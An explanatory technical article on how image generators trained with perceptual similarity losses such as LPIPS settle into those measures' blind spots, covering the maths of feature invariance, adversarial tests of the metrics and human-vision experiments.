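# How image generators exploit blind spots in the similarity measures that train them

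## How similarity measures train image generators

An image generator is a neural network that outputs a picture. The best-known kind are text-to-image systems, which turn a typed prompt into a picture, but the term also covers networks that sharpen blurry photos, restore heavily compressed ones, or act as the decoder of an autoencoder (a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it). Training any of these networks requires a number for how far an output is from what it should have been. For many generators, that number comes from a similarity measure, which is a formula or a second network that scores how alike two images are.

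### The gradient is the only feedback

The generator is a function $G_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, which number about a billion in some current research models. It takes an input $x$, which may be random noise, a code or a damaged photo, and outputs an image $\hat y = G_\theta(x)$. The training set supplies the real image $y$ that the generator should have produced. The similarity measure compares the two images and returns a loss $\mathcal{L}(\hat y, y)$, a single number that is low when the measure scores them as alike.

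The training program then works out how the loss would change if each pixel of $\hat y$ became slightly brighter or darker. It carries these derivatives back through the generator by the chain rule, so that every parameter gets a derivative of its own, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left(\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat y}$$

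Here $\eta$ is the step size. This update is one step of gradient descent, and a training run repeats it many times. In *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation*, Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) took 390,600 such steps to train a text-to-image generator on 100 million images.

In that product, only $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \hat y$ carries information about image quality. The other factor describes how the generator's pixels respond to its parameters, and it would be the same under any measure. The generator therefore learns what makes a picture good only through the measure's derivatives. If a change to the image doesn't change the score, the derivative along that change is zero, and training does not discourage it even if the result is ugly.

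### Why squared pixel error blurs

The simplest measure subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. Strictly speaking, it has no blind spots, because any difference in any pixel increases the total. But the total is often a very poor measure of how different the images look.

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives the example of a "zebra" pattern of black stripes (value 0) and white stripes (value 1), shifted sideways by exactly one stripe. The shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the squared error is 1 per pixel. A flat grey image (value 0.5) is off by 0.5 at each pixel, for a squared error of 0.25. In Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares, the grey image is twice as close to the original as the shifted stripes are.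 Yet most people would call the shifted pattern almost perfect and the grey image a total failure.

Suppose the generator has enough information to place stripes in the image but not to determine which of the two positions is right. If it picks one, its error per pixel is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. If it outputs grey, its error is always 0.25. Grey is therefore the best output under this loss, and a well-trained generator will converge on it. In general, the output that minimises expected squared error is the mean of all the images that could have been correct. Averaging many sharp images whose edges and hairs are in slightly different places produces a blurred one.

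Another problem is that pixel distance ignores which part of an image has changed. Agarwal and colleagues show a photo of three airplanes against a cloudy sky, with noise added to one of two small patches. Noise in one patch spoils the subject of the photo, while noise in the other alters a bit of background cloud, yet both changes have the same pixel distance from the original. *FeaTok* (2026) notes that pixel-by-pixel scores also penalise small shifts of texture that people barely notice.

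### Comparing features

The usual remedy is to stop comparing pixels and compare features, the numbers that a network computes from an image at its inner layers. The network is typically a recognition network, meaning one that has learned to name the objects in photographs; AlexNet and VGG are two older ones that still turn up everywhere in this literature. If $C$ is the part of such a network up to some chosen layer, the feature distance is

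$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = \left\lVert C(\hat y) - C(y) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The weights of $C$ usually stay frozen during training. The derivatives pass from the loss through $C$ to the pixels, and from there into the generator. A feature distance used this way is called a perceptual loss.

Dosovitskiy and Brox argue for including features of a convolutional recognition network in the loss because people care little about the exact location of fine details but a good deal about whether details of the right kind are there. The features behave in a roughly similar way, changing little under small, smooth deformations and a lot when edges or textures disappear. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders on 64×64-pixel crops with several losses. The version trained on squared pixel error had a normalised pixel error of 15.3%, against 21.5% for a version whose loss included AlexNet features.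 Despite its higher pixel error, the AlexNet version kept more of the texture and its images weren't blurred, though it tended to corrupt fine details such as flower petals.

That second loss also included a pixel term and a discriminator (a network trained alongside the generator to tell its images from real ones). Dosovitskiy and Brox added the discriminator because optimising the feature distance alone typically leaves high-frequency artifacts, so the problem was known from the start.

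### LPIPS and the test behind it

The most widely used feature distance is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. For an original $x$ and an altered version $x_0$ it is

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left( f^{\,l}_{ij} - f^{\,l}_{0,ij} \right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

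It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- Layer $l$ of the recognition network lays its features out on a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions, with one number per channel at each position. (A channel is, loosely, a detector for one kind of pattern.) LPIPS divides the list of numbers at each position by its own length, which gives $f^{\,l}_{ij}$ for the original and $f^{\,l}_{0,ij}$ for the altered image. This discards how strongly the layer responds overall and keeps the mix of patterns.
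- The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each channel's difference gets its own weight from $w_l$, and the formula then squares the results and adds them up.
- Dividing by $H_l W_l$ averages over all positions in the grid.
- The outer sum adds up the layers, five of them in the VGG version.

This amounts to a cosine distance between features when every weight is set to 1. The "learned" part of LPIPS is its weights (1,472 for VGG), which Zhang and colleagues fitted to human judgments.

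The judgments came from a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test, in which participants saw a 64×64-pixel patch and two altered copies and picked the copy closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues collected roughly 484,000 such choices, which took about three seconds each on average. The altered copies included patches with noise, blur, warping or JPEG compression, outputs of 96 small autoencoders built to produce typical network artifacts, and outputs of real systems for tasks such as colourising photos and raising their resolution. To fit the weights, the researchers computed the distance from the original to each copy, fed both distances to a small extra network that predicted which copy people would choose, and adjusted the weights to improve the prediction. After each step they reset any negative weight to zero, since a larger difference in a feature shouldn't reduce the computed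 distance between two images.

A measure scores well on the 2AFC test if its choices match those of many participants. People don't fully agree with one another, so humans score well below 100%.

| Agreement with human choices | All six test sets | Outputs of real systems only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73.9% | 69.5% |
| Pixel distance | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| SSIM (an older hand-written formula) | 63.1% | 59.8% |
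| Untrained network | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| AlexNet features, equal weights | 68.9% | 65.0% |
| AlexNet features, fitted weights | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| VGG features, equal weights | 67.0% | 62.6% |
| VGG features, fitted weights | 69.2% | 64.1% |

LPIPS closes about 60% of the gap between pixel distance and human judgment, a good result for such a simple method, but the fitted weights account for little of this gain. On the outputs of real systems, fitting adds 0.3 points for AlexNet and 1.5 for VGG. Most of the gain comes from the networks' existing features, so LPIPS also misses most of what those features miss. Fitting even discards some information. In the AlexNet version, about 80% of the fitted weights in the first layer, the one nearest the pixels, are exactly zero, compared with 28% in the last.

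The 2AFC test also doesn't check how a measure performs as a training loss. It has the measure rank altered images that already exist, while a generator in training keeps producing new images, and each step moves them to wherever the score improves. Zhang and colleagues did include outputs from networks trained partly on VGG features, so their data contains some artifacts of this kind, but none of those networks could have trained against LPIPS, which didn't exist yet. The software's PyPI page, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, hints at the difference between testing and training by listing the AlexNet version as giving the best scores and the VGG version as closer to the traditional perceptual loss "when used for optimization". The VGG version is the usual choice for training, although it scores lower in the table.

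### Where these losses are in use now

Perceptual losses are nearly standard in the autoencoders behind large image models. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the autoencoder in its *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) on the sum of a pixel loss, LPIPS and a term that aligns the codes with another network's features. The team dropped the discriminator because it found that the pixel loss and LPIPS give sharp results without one, given enough data and training. In its earlier *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the team reduced grid artifacts in repetitive textures such as bushes by rebalancing the pixel and perceptual losses.

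More recently, researchers have used the same losses to train the generators themselves. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (January 2026) describes pixel MeanFlow, a generator that turns random noise into a finished image in a single pass. With squared error alone, it reached an FID of 9.56. FID measures the distance between the feature statistics of two large sets of images, here generated and real ones, and lower is better. Adding LPIPS on VGG features reduced the FID to 5.62, and also adding a variant built on a newer network, ConvNeXt-V2, reduced it to 3.53. These gains are large, but FID uses features from Inception, a recognition network like VGG, so it is not a fully independent check on a generator trained with VGG features. *PixelGen* (Ma, Xu and Zhang, 2026) likewise adds LPIPS and a second perceptual loss to a generator that works directly in pixels.

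Another approach needs no recognition network. Many generators output a compressed code, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. Their standard training compares codes by squared error without running the decoder, so the generator gets no feedback on the picture its code will produce. In *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives*, Berrada Ifriqi, Astolfi and colleagues (2025) run the correct code and the generated code part of the way through the decoder and compare the decoder's features. They report that this "latent perceptual loss" improved FID by 6% to 20%. The images matched real ones better in high-frequency detail and somewhat worse at middle frequencies. Comparing the fully decoded pixels instead made FID worse than using no extra loss. *Flow Straight to Reality* (2026) uses a closely related loss to train a network that restores damaged images.

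### What a score can miss

A network has an *invariance* when its output stays the same under a certain change to its input. For example, a network that labels a photo "dog" is invariant to a two-pixel shift if it gives the shifted photo the same label. Invariance is useful for classifying images, but it can be harmful in a loss. One of the networks Dosovitskiy and Brox tried had been explicitly trained to be invariant to colour changes, and the autoencoder trained on its features failed to preserve exact colours.

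A *blind spot* is an image change that people see but the measure scores as little or nothing, such as faint green and pink speckle across a face in a portrait. *Chroma Clues* (2026) describes a test that added noise of equivalent size to either the brightness or the colour of a photo. LPIPS consistently scored the brightness noise as the larger change. Some of that difference is appropriate because human vision is also less sharp for colour than for brightness, so colour noise counts as a blind spot only when people would notice it.

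A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Somebody who stores a photo of a receipt wants to read the total later, and a pixel score is a proxy for that. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* points out that a slight distortion of a pen stroke or printed character may barely change such a score and still make the character unreadable.

When researchers say that a generator "exploits" the blind spots of its proxy, they are describing where optimisation ends up, not implying intent. The same measure can improve a generator or make it much worse, depending on what else is in the loss. Agarwal and colleagues trained one generator design with different losses and scored the results by a Fréchet distance (the family FID belongs to) on the features of DINOv2, a network that plays no part in LPIPS. Lower scores are better. Pixel loss alone gave 66.84, pixel loss with LPIPS gave 48.65,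 and LPIPS alone gave 158.45. The question is when a generator that keeps improving by a fixed measure stops looking better to people, and how far that point can be delayed.

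## Image changes a similarity measure cannot see

A feature distance compares only the features of two images. If the features are the same, it scores the images as identical, however different they look.

### One-to-one and many-to-one maps

The feature distance between images $x$ and $y$ is $d(x, y) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert_2^2$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features of $x$.

The map $\phi$ is *one-to-one* if different images always have different features, and *many-to-one* if at least two different images share the same features. All the images that the measure scores as perfect copies of $x$ make up its zero-distance set:

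$$Z(x) = \{\, y : \phi(y) = \phi(x) \,\}$$

This set contains only $x$ itself if the map is one-to-one. The simplest case is pixel distance, where $\phi(x) = x$. With a many-to-one map, $Z(x)$ also contains other images for at least some $x$. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) uses the word *metamers* for distinct inputs that produce nearly identical activations in a chosen layer of a network. Two images can match at one layer and differ at another, so adding layers to a measure can shrink $Z(x)$ but never enlarge it.

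A similarity measure can have a large zero-distance set without being defective, because human vision also discards a lot of information. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that a small number of perceptual dimensions, far fewer than an image has pixels, can account for people's quality judgments. Ideally, $Z(x)$ would contain exactly the images that look the same as $x$, so any member that looks different is a blind spot.

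### A four-pixel example

Take a greyscale image of four pixels in a row, with values from 0 to 255, and let $\phi$ average neighbouring pairs:

$$\phi(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = \left( \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2},\; \frac{x_3 + x_4}{2} \right)$$

The flat grey image (100, 100, 100, 100) and the striped image (0, 200, 0, 200) both have the features (100, 100). The feature distance between them is zero, although every pixel differs by 100 and the mean squared pixel error is 10,000. One pixel of each pair can have any value from 0 to 200 as long as the pair averages 100, so with whole-number values 40,401 images share these features.

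Suppose the flat image $y$ is the target and the generator outputs the stripes $\hat y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat y} = 2 J^{\top} \left( \phi(\hat y) - \phi(y) \right)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row per feature and one column per pixel. The bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the stripes alone.

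Starting from a worse image doesn't help remove the stripes. The output (20, 220, 20, 220) is striped and too bright, with features (120, 120). Its gradient is (20, 20, 20, 20), so gradient descent on the pixels darkens all four equally and ends at (0, 200, 0, 200), where the brightness is right but the stripes are as strong as before.

The matrix $J^{\top}J$ shows which changes the measure registers. Here

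$$J = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{\top}J = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a perfect output changes by $v$, its features move by $Jv$ and the distance rises from zero to $v^{\top} J^{\top} J v$. An eigenvector of $J^{\top}J$ is a direction that the matrix only stretches, by a factor called the eigenvalue. A change of length 1 along an eigenvector therefore produces a distance equal to its eigenvalue.

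| Direction of change | Effect on the image | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Brightens the left pair | ½ |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Brightens the right pair | ½ |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Adds a stripe to the left pair | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Adds a stripe to the right pair | 0 |

As a check on one row, multiplying $J^{\top}J$ by (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (½, ½, 0, 0), half the original vector. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives the zero vector.

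Many recognition networks, including VGG and AlexNet, use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group and drops the rest. Applied to the same pairs, max pooling turns (100, 40, 100, 40) into (100, 100), and either 40 could be any value from 0 to 100 without changing the result. The eigenvalues at this image are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Unlike averaging, which ignores the same stripes in every image, max pooling ignores changes that depend on which pixel in each pair is larger, and those changes affect the result once the smaller pixel exceeds its neighbour. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, argue that max pooling leaves extra blind spots to exploit, because many activations inside the network can change without affecting later layers. In a real network the pooled values are features, so a pooling step hides an image change only if the largest feature in each group stays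 the same.

### Counting the lost directions

If $\phi$ maps $N$ pixel values to $M < N$ features, then at least $N - M$ eigenvalues of $J^{\top}J$ are zero. For example, *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) builds a distance on an early layer of DINOv2, a vision network trained without human judgments of similarity. The distance's main term keeps 64 numbers for each patch of 14×14 pixels, which holds 588 colour values. So at any image, at least 89% of the pixel directions leave that term unchanged to first order.

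JLD agrees with human ratings better than LPIPS does on the four standard databases that Saini and colleagues tried, even though it ignores many directions. People apparently barely notice changes along many of those directions either. For one photo, Saini and colleagues compared heavy JPEG compression with colour noise of nearly the same pixel error. People rated the noisy version far higher, at 4.47 against 1.66, and JLD put the JPEG version about four times as far from the original as the noisy one. The noise changed the early features a lot, but mostly along directions that have little effect on the network's final output, and JLD discards those.

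Good agreement with ratings is limited evidence, though, because human raters have never seen most of the changes that JLD ignores. The database used in this example has 120 distorted versions of each photo, while a photo of ordinary size can change in hundreds of thousands of independent directions.

Counting values doesn't settle whether LPIPS misses any image changes. The first VGG layer it uses has 64 channels at full resolution, compared with three colour values per pixel, so it has more than enough values to record every change. LPIPS may still not give each change a reasonable weight.

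### Directions that LPIPS barely registers

For a small change $v$ to an image $x_0$, the distance has a simple approximation. It is zero at $v = 0$ and can't go lower, so its first derivatives vanish there and the leading term is quadratic:

$$d(x_0, x_0 + v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the distance. For the plain feature distance above, $H = 2J^{\top}J$. The distance increases steeply along eigenvectors of $H$ with large eigenvalues and barely changes along those with eigenvalues close to zero.

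Kettunen and colleagues measured these eigenvalues for LPIPS. The Hessian of a 400×400 colour image has 480,000 rows and columns, so they didn't compute every eigenvalue. They found the extremes by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until only the dominant direction is left, and estimated the spread by sampling. They averaged the figures over ten photos. To make measures with different scales comparable, they divided each eigenvalue by the mean eigenvalue, so an average direction has the value 1.

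| Quantity for LPIPS | Value | Image size |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4,540 | 400×400 |
| Variance of the eigenvalues | 422 | 400×400 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.0000055 | 64×64 |
| Condition number (largest divided by smallest) | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 64×64 |

The condition number is not the first row divided by the third, because those two rows come from different image sizes.

A variance of 422 is very large for eigenvalues that cannot be negative and have a mean of 1. The variance would be the same if 1 in 423 directions shared all the sensitivity equally and the rest had none. The real distribution is less simple, but most of the eigenvalues must be well below the mean.

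The score grows with the square of the change, so the square root of the condition number gives the relative size of the pixel changes. A change along the flattest direction has to be about 10,600 times as large as one along the steepest to produce the same score. This ratio holds only very close to the original image, where the quadratic approximation is good, and it doesn't measure how far the flat directions extend.

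For training, a tiny eigenvalue is almost as bad as zero. If gradient descent adjusts the pixels directly, then near the target each step multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The step size $\eta$ has to stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, or the error along the steepest direction grows. With $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, one step removes the error along the steepest direction but shrinks the error along the flattest by only about one part in 110 million. After 390,600 steps, the length of the training run by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, more than 99% of that error would remain. This is a rough illustration, because real training adjusts the generator's parameters instead of the pixels, and common optimisers rescale their steps.

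### Blindness and oversensitivity

Kettunen and colleagues set out two conditions for a measure $d$ that agrees with human vision:

- **C1:** $d(a, b)$ is large when people see a large difference between $a$ and $b$.
- **C2:** $d(a, b)$ is small when people consider $a$ and $b$ similar.

A measure that breaks C1 misses some changes that people can see, while one that breaks C2 is oversensitive and gives a large distance to a change that people hardly see. Pixel distance is oversensitive, as with the shifted zebra stripes. Kettunen and colleagues showed that LPIPS has both problems, using one attack for each condition.

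Their attack on C1, called A1, starts from a source photo $a$ and an unrelated target photo $b$. It looks for an image as close to the target as possible in pixel distance, without letting the LPIPS distance from the source exceed a small limit:

$$\min_x \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(a, x) \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the LPIPS distance between the source and the anchor, a slightly noisy copy of it, so any image that passes is at least as close to the source as the anchor is by that measure. Over 30 photos, the images produced by attacking the VGG version of LPIPS were on average 16.2 times as far from the source as the anchor in pixel distance. The figure was 15.2 for a version built on SqueezeNet, a smaller recognition network. Pixel distance doesn't measure how different images look, but the results in the published examples differ wildly from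 the source. E-LPIPS, the modified measure that Kettunen and colleagues propose, resisted the attack much better.

The attack on C2, called A2, swaps the roles. It keeps the image within a small pixel distance of the source and pushes the LPIPS score as high as it will go:

$$\max_x \; d(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert a - x \rVert_2^2 \le \varepsilon$$

The resulting images look much like the source, but their average distance from it under the VGG version of LPIPS was 3.12 times the average distance between two different photos in the dataset.

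Other similarity measures are oversensitive too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 examples from the 2AFC data behind LPIPS in which every participant had picked the same altered copy. They then made imperceptible changes to that copy until a measure rated the other one as closer to the original. Every measure they tested was vulnerable, including the older hand-written formulas. One successful attack changes only a single pixel.

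For a generator that minimises the score, blindness is more dangerous than oversensitivity. Training moves away from the very high-scoring images that A2 finds, but nothing in the loss pushes a generator away from the images that A1 finds, which look wrong but have low scores. A1 shows only that such images exist, not that a generator will produce them, because it pulls the image towards an unrelated photo, which ordinary training doesn't do. Oversensitivity still hinders training, because the steepest direction limits the step size for all the others.

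Another experiment by Kettunen and colleagues is closer to ordinary training, since it only minimises LPIPS and has no unrelated target. They took ten copies of a photo, each with different random noise, and searched for the image with the smallest total squared LPIPS distance to all ten. The search converged, but the resulting image looked even less like the copies than their plain pixel average did, which was smooth because the noise cancelled. The same thing happened with ten slightly shifted copies.

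These attacks look for extreme cases. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests 34 measures on everyday patterns, using methods from human vision experiments. One test compares a plain grey field with the same field plus a faint patch of stripes, and varies the contrast and width of the stripes. A measure that matches human vision should give equal scores to stripes that are equally far above people's detection threshold. The VGG version of LPIPS had an alignment score of only 0.291, against 0.89 for the best measure, ColorVideoVDP, which uses the same model of human sensitivity as the test. Like people, LPIPS is most sensitive to stripes of a particular width, but that width differs from the human one, so LPIPS is too sensitive to some patterns and not sensitive enough to others.

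LPIPS with VGG scored 0.903, the best of all the measures, on a test in which random noise partly hides the pattern. So it seems to handle distortions hidden by texture fairly well, but faint ones on plain backgrounds poorly.

How heavily LPIPS weights colour relative to brightness depends on how the two are matched. In the *Chroma Clues* test mentioned earlier, LPIPS scored colour noise lower than brightness noise of equivalent size. But when Hammou and colleagues used patterns whose contrast looks equally strong to people, LPIPS generally gave too much weight to colour.

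### Maximum differentiation competition

A1 and A2 are related to an older method. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) wanted to compare two models of perception without collecting ratings for a huge number of images. Even thousands of rated images cover almost none of the space of possible images, so they had a computer synthesise the few images on which the two models disagree most.

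The procedure starts from a reference image with some random noise added. One measure, $M_1$, has a certain score for this noisy image, and many other images have that same score. Among those, the computer searches for the image that the other measure, $M_2$, rates best and the one it rates worst. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two measures, each step follows the part of $g_2$ that leaves $M_1$ unchanged:

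$$g = g_2 - \frac{g_2^{\top} g_1}{g_1^{\top} g_1}\, g_1$$

A step of finite length slightly changes the score, so a small correction along $g_1$ then restores its exact value. Repeating the procedure with the two measures' roles swapped produces a second pair of images. People pick the better image in each pair. If they easily agree on a pair, the measure that scored its two images as equal does not capture an obvious difference.

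Wang and Simoncelli tested mean squared pixel error against SSIM, the hand-written formula from the earlier table, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images twice. The pairs were made from ten photos at ten noise levels. At low noise levels, the participants were guessing. At medium and high levels, they could reliably pick the better of two images with equal pixel error, because one kept the structure of the photo and the other had lost much of it. They found it harder to choose between images with equal SSIM, and at high noise levels they disagreed about which was better. Wang and Simoncelli concluded that SSIM is the better of the two models but still not a good one, since both images in an equal-SSIM pair could have very noticeable artifacts.

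The method can refute a measure but can't prove one right, because the search may get stuck before it reaches the most damaging image. A pair of images that look different counts against the measure even if the search got stuck, but a pair that look alike is only weak evidence for it.

Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, ran half of this competition on newer measures. They added noise to a photo, held the pixel error at that level, and minimised the perceptual distance for 1,000 steps. Minimising LPIPS, SSIM or any of six other measures left unnatural artifacts, even when the fixed error was as small as about 14 grey levels out of 255. These artifacts are direct evidence of blind spots, because the search did nothing except improve the score.

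Ohayon and colleagues introduce a ninth measure in the same work, and it gave clean-looking images. It compares how an ideal denoiser would treat two images at many noise levels, and they prove that it is zero only when the images are identical. The proof rules out exact blind spots but not directions with tiny eigenvalues. The new measure also needed a special schedule that worked through the noise levels in order, so its comparison with the other eight was not quite equal. Ohayon and colleagues judged the images themselves instead of testing viewers.

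### Eigen-distortions

Maximum differentiation needs two measures. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, found a way to test one at a time, using the matrix $J^{\top}J$ from the four-pixel example. They assume that an observer sees the features $\phi(x)$ plus a little random noise. Under that assumption, $J^{\top}J$ is the Fisher information matrix, a standard quantity in statistics that limits how well anyone could detect a small change from noisy responses. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the smallest detectable change is at least

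$$T = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

where $\beta$ depends on the amount of noise. The eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are therefore the model's predictions of the most and least noticeable distortions of that particular image. Berardino and colleagues call them eigen-distortions and compute them by power iteration.

They then measured how well people see these distortions. On each trial, a participant saw a photo and a distorted copy for one second each and said which looked more distorted. After 120 trials per distortion, the researchers estimated the strength at which the participant was right 75% of the time. If a model resembles human vision, its "least noticeable" distortion should have to be far stronger than its "most noticeable" one for people to notice it.

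With ten participants and six photos, early layers of VGG did moderately well and deeper layers did worse. The distortions predicted to be most noticeable were easier to see for deeper layers than for early ones, but so, generally, were those predicted to be least noticeable. The deeper layers therefore had blind spots, since people could readily detect changes to which these layers hardly respond. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the cause may be invariances learned in training or the network's structure, since the deepest layer they tested outputs fewer numbers than the image has pixels.

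A follow-up with 19 participants is more troubling for LPIPS-like measures. Berardino and colleagues fitted several models to a database of human quality ratings. One was a weighted sum of squared feature differences across 13 VGG layers, which is close to LPIPS in design. Another was an ordinary four-layer network with 436,908 parameters, and a third imitated early processing in the visual system with 12 parameters. On ratings held back from the fitting, the three were nearly tied, with correlations of 0.84, 0.86 and 0.82. On eigen-distortions, the 12-parameter model was clearly the best, and the other two did somewhat worse than early VGG layers that had never been fitted to ratings. So a measure can predict ratings well and still be badly wrong about how visible changes are in the directions it responds to least. However, the test covered only two directions per image and used distortions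 near the edge of visibility, while generator artifacts can be much stronger.

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to many models at once by searching for the two distortions of an image on which the models disagree most. It uses two distortions however many models there are, whereas eigen-distortions would require two for every model, which quickly becomes too many to show to people. Across 100 photos, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured areas, and ResNet50, a later recognition network, was more sensitive to changes in smooth areas. Feather and colleagues didn't run a human experiment, but their result suggests that measures built on different networks have partly different blind spots. *MAME* (2025) uses people's responses to adjust how far it moves an image along components of a network's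 features until they notice the change. People appeared to be less sensitive to changes based on low-level features, such as those in a network's first layer.

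## Why recognition networks ignore noise, blur and small shifts

The features behind LPIPS and similar measures come from networks trained to classify objects. A slightly noisy, blurred or shifted photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a network can lower its training loss by giving all these versions similar outputs. Some operations inside the network also discard information regardless of its training.

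### Invariance from training

*Data augmentation* means altering the training images at random while keeping their labels. Suppose the alteration is random noise $n$ with variance $\sigma^2$ at every pixel. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for image $x$, $t$ the output it should give, and $J$ the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. For small noise, $f(x+n) \approx f(x) + Jn$, and the average squared error is

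$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+n) - t \rVert^2 \approx \lVert f(x) - t \rVert^2 + \sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}(J^{\top}J)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues. (Classifiers normally train on a different loss, but squared error keeps the algebra short.) The first term is the ordinary error on the clean image. The second grows with the eigenvalues of $J^{\top}J$, which measured sensitivity in the four-pixel example. Training on noisy images therefore makes the network less sensitive to pixel changes in general, except in directions that it needs for telling one label from another.

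Recognition networks more often train on random crops and mirror images, which similarly encourage them to tolerate shifts. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained networks with noise at four strengths. As the noise got stronger, the networks' features agreed much less with people's similarity judgments on the artificially distorted patches in the 2AFC data, some of which contain noise. This is fairly direct evidence that teaching a network to ignore a distortion makes its features worse at judging it.

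Training acts on a network's final output, whereas a feature distance usually compares inner layers, which can still hold differences that the output lacks. Saini and colleagues measured this gap in DINOv2. They calculated how much of the squared movement that distortions cause in the features after the first of 12 blocks lies in the 64 directions, out of 384, that affect the output most. If distortions favoured no direction, the share would be 16.7%. The median over 24 types of distortion was 10.6%, and the share for the colour noise in the earlier comparison with JPEG was 6.4%. So most of what these distortions do to the early features hardly reaches the output. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled photos, so this effect does not require training on labels.

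### Invariance from the architecture

*Stride* is the step between the positions where a layer applies its filters. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, so it applies each filter only at every fourth pixel. Fine patterns can then look the same as coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, if you sample every fourth pixel, a wave that repeats every 5 pixels gives exactly the same values as one that repeats every 20. AlexNet's filters cover more than one pixel, and some may respond more strongly to one of the two patterns, which reduces the confusion but doesn't rule it out. The standard remedy is to blur the signal before skipping positions, but many networks omit this step.

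Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each group. If the groups are pairs, a bright spot can move from one position to the other within a pair without changing the result, but an equally small move into the next pair changes it. Max pooling therefore ignores only some small shifts. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) cite an experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which a one-pixel shift changed a classifier's top answer for 30% of 1,000 images.

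*Rectification* replaces every negative response with zero. Responses of −3 and −30 both become 0, so the channel no longer records how badly the image failed to match its pattern. Another channel with the opposite filter could keep that information, but the network won't necessarily have one.

*Feature normalisation* in LPIPS discards the overall strength of the response, so the features (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). If halving the contrast of a patch halved all its features, LPIPS would not detect the change. Real layers add constants to their responses, so normalisation rarely removes the effect of a contrast change completely.

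### The 2016 comparator experiments

If a network's invariances show up as flaws in the images of a generator trained on its features, then swapping the network should change those flaws. Dosovitskiy and Brox tried this in 2016. They trained one autoencoder design on 64×64-pixel crops from 100,000 unlabelled photos. The encoder compressed each crop's 12,288 colour values to 512 numbers, so the decoder couldn't restore everything, and the loss function determined what the autoencoder kept.

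Two of the four losses compared only pixels. The other two combined a pixel term, a discriminator and a feature distance, and differed only in the *comparator*, the network that supplied the features. One used AlexNet up to its third convolutional layer, and the other used the same part of Exemplar-CNN, a smaller network trained to tell image patches apart regardless of changes in colour.

| Loss | Pixel error | Objects named correctly from the 512 numbers |
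|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Absolute pixel error | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| Three terms, Exemplar-CNN | 19.8% | 50.1% |
| Three terms, AlexNet | 21.5% | 52.3% |

A pixel error of 100% means the output is as far from the original as a randomly chosen test image is. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that was given only the 512 numbers. Both comparators raised this accuracy a lot, so the same invariances that reduced pixel accuracy let the 512 numbers hold more information about the objects.

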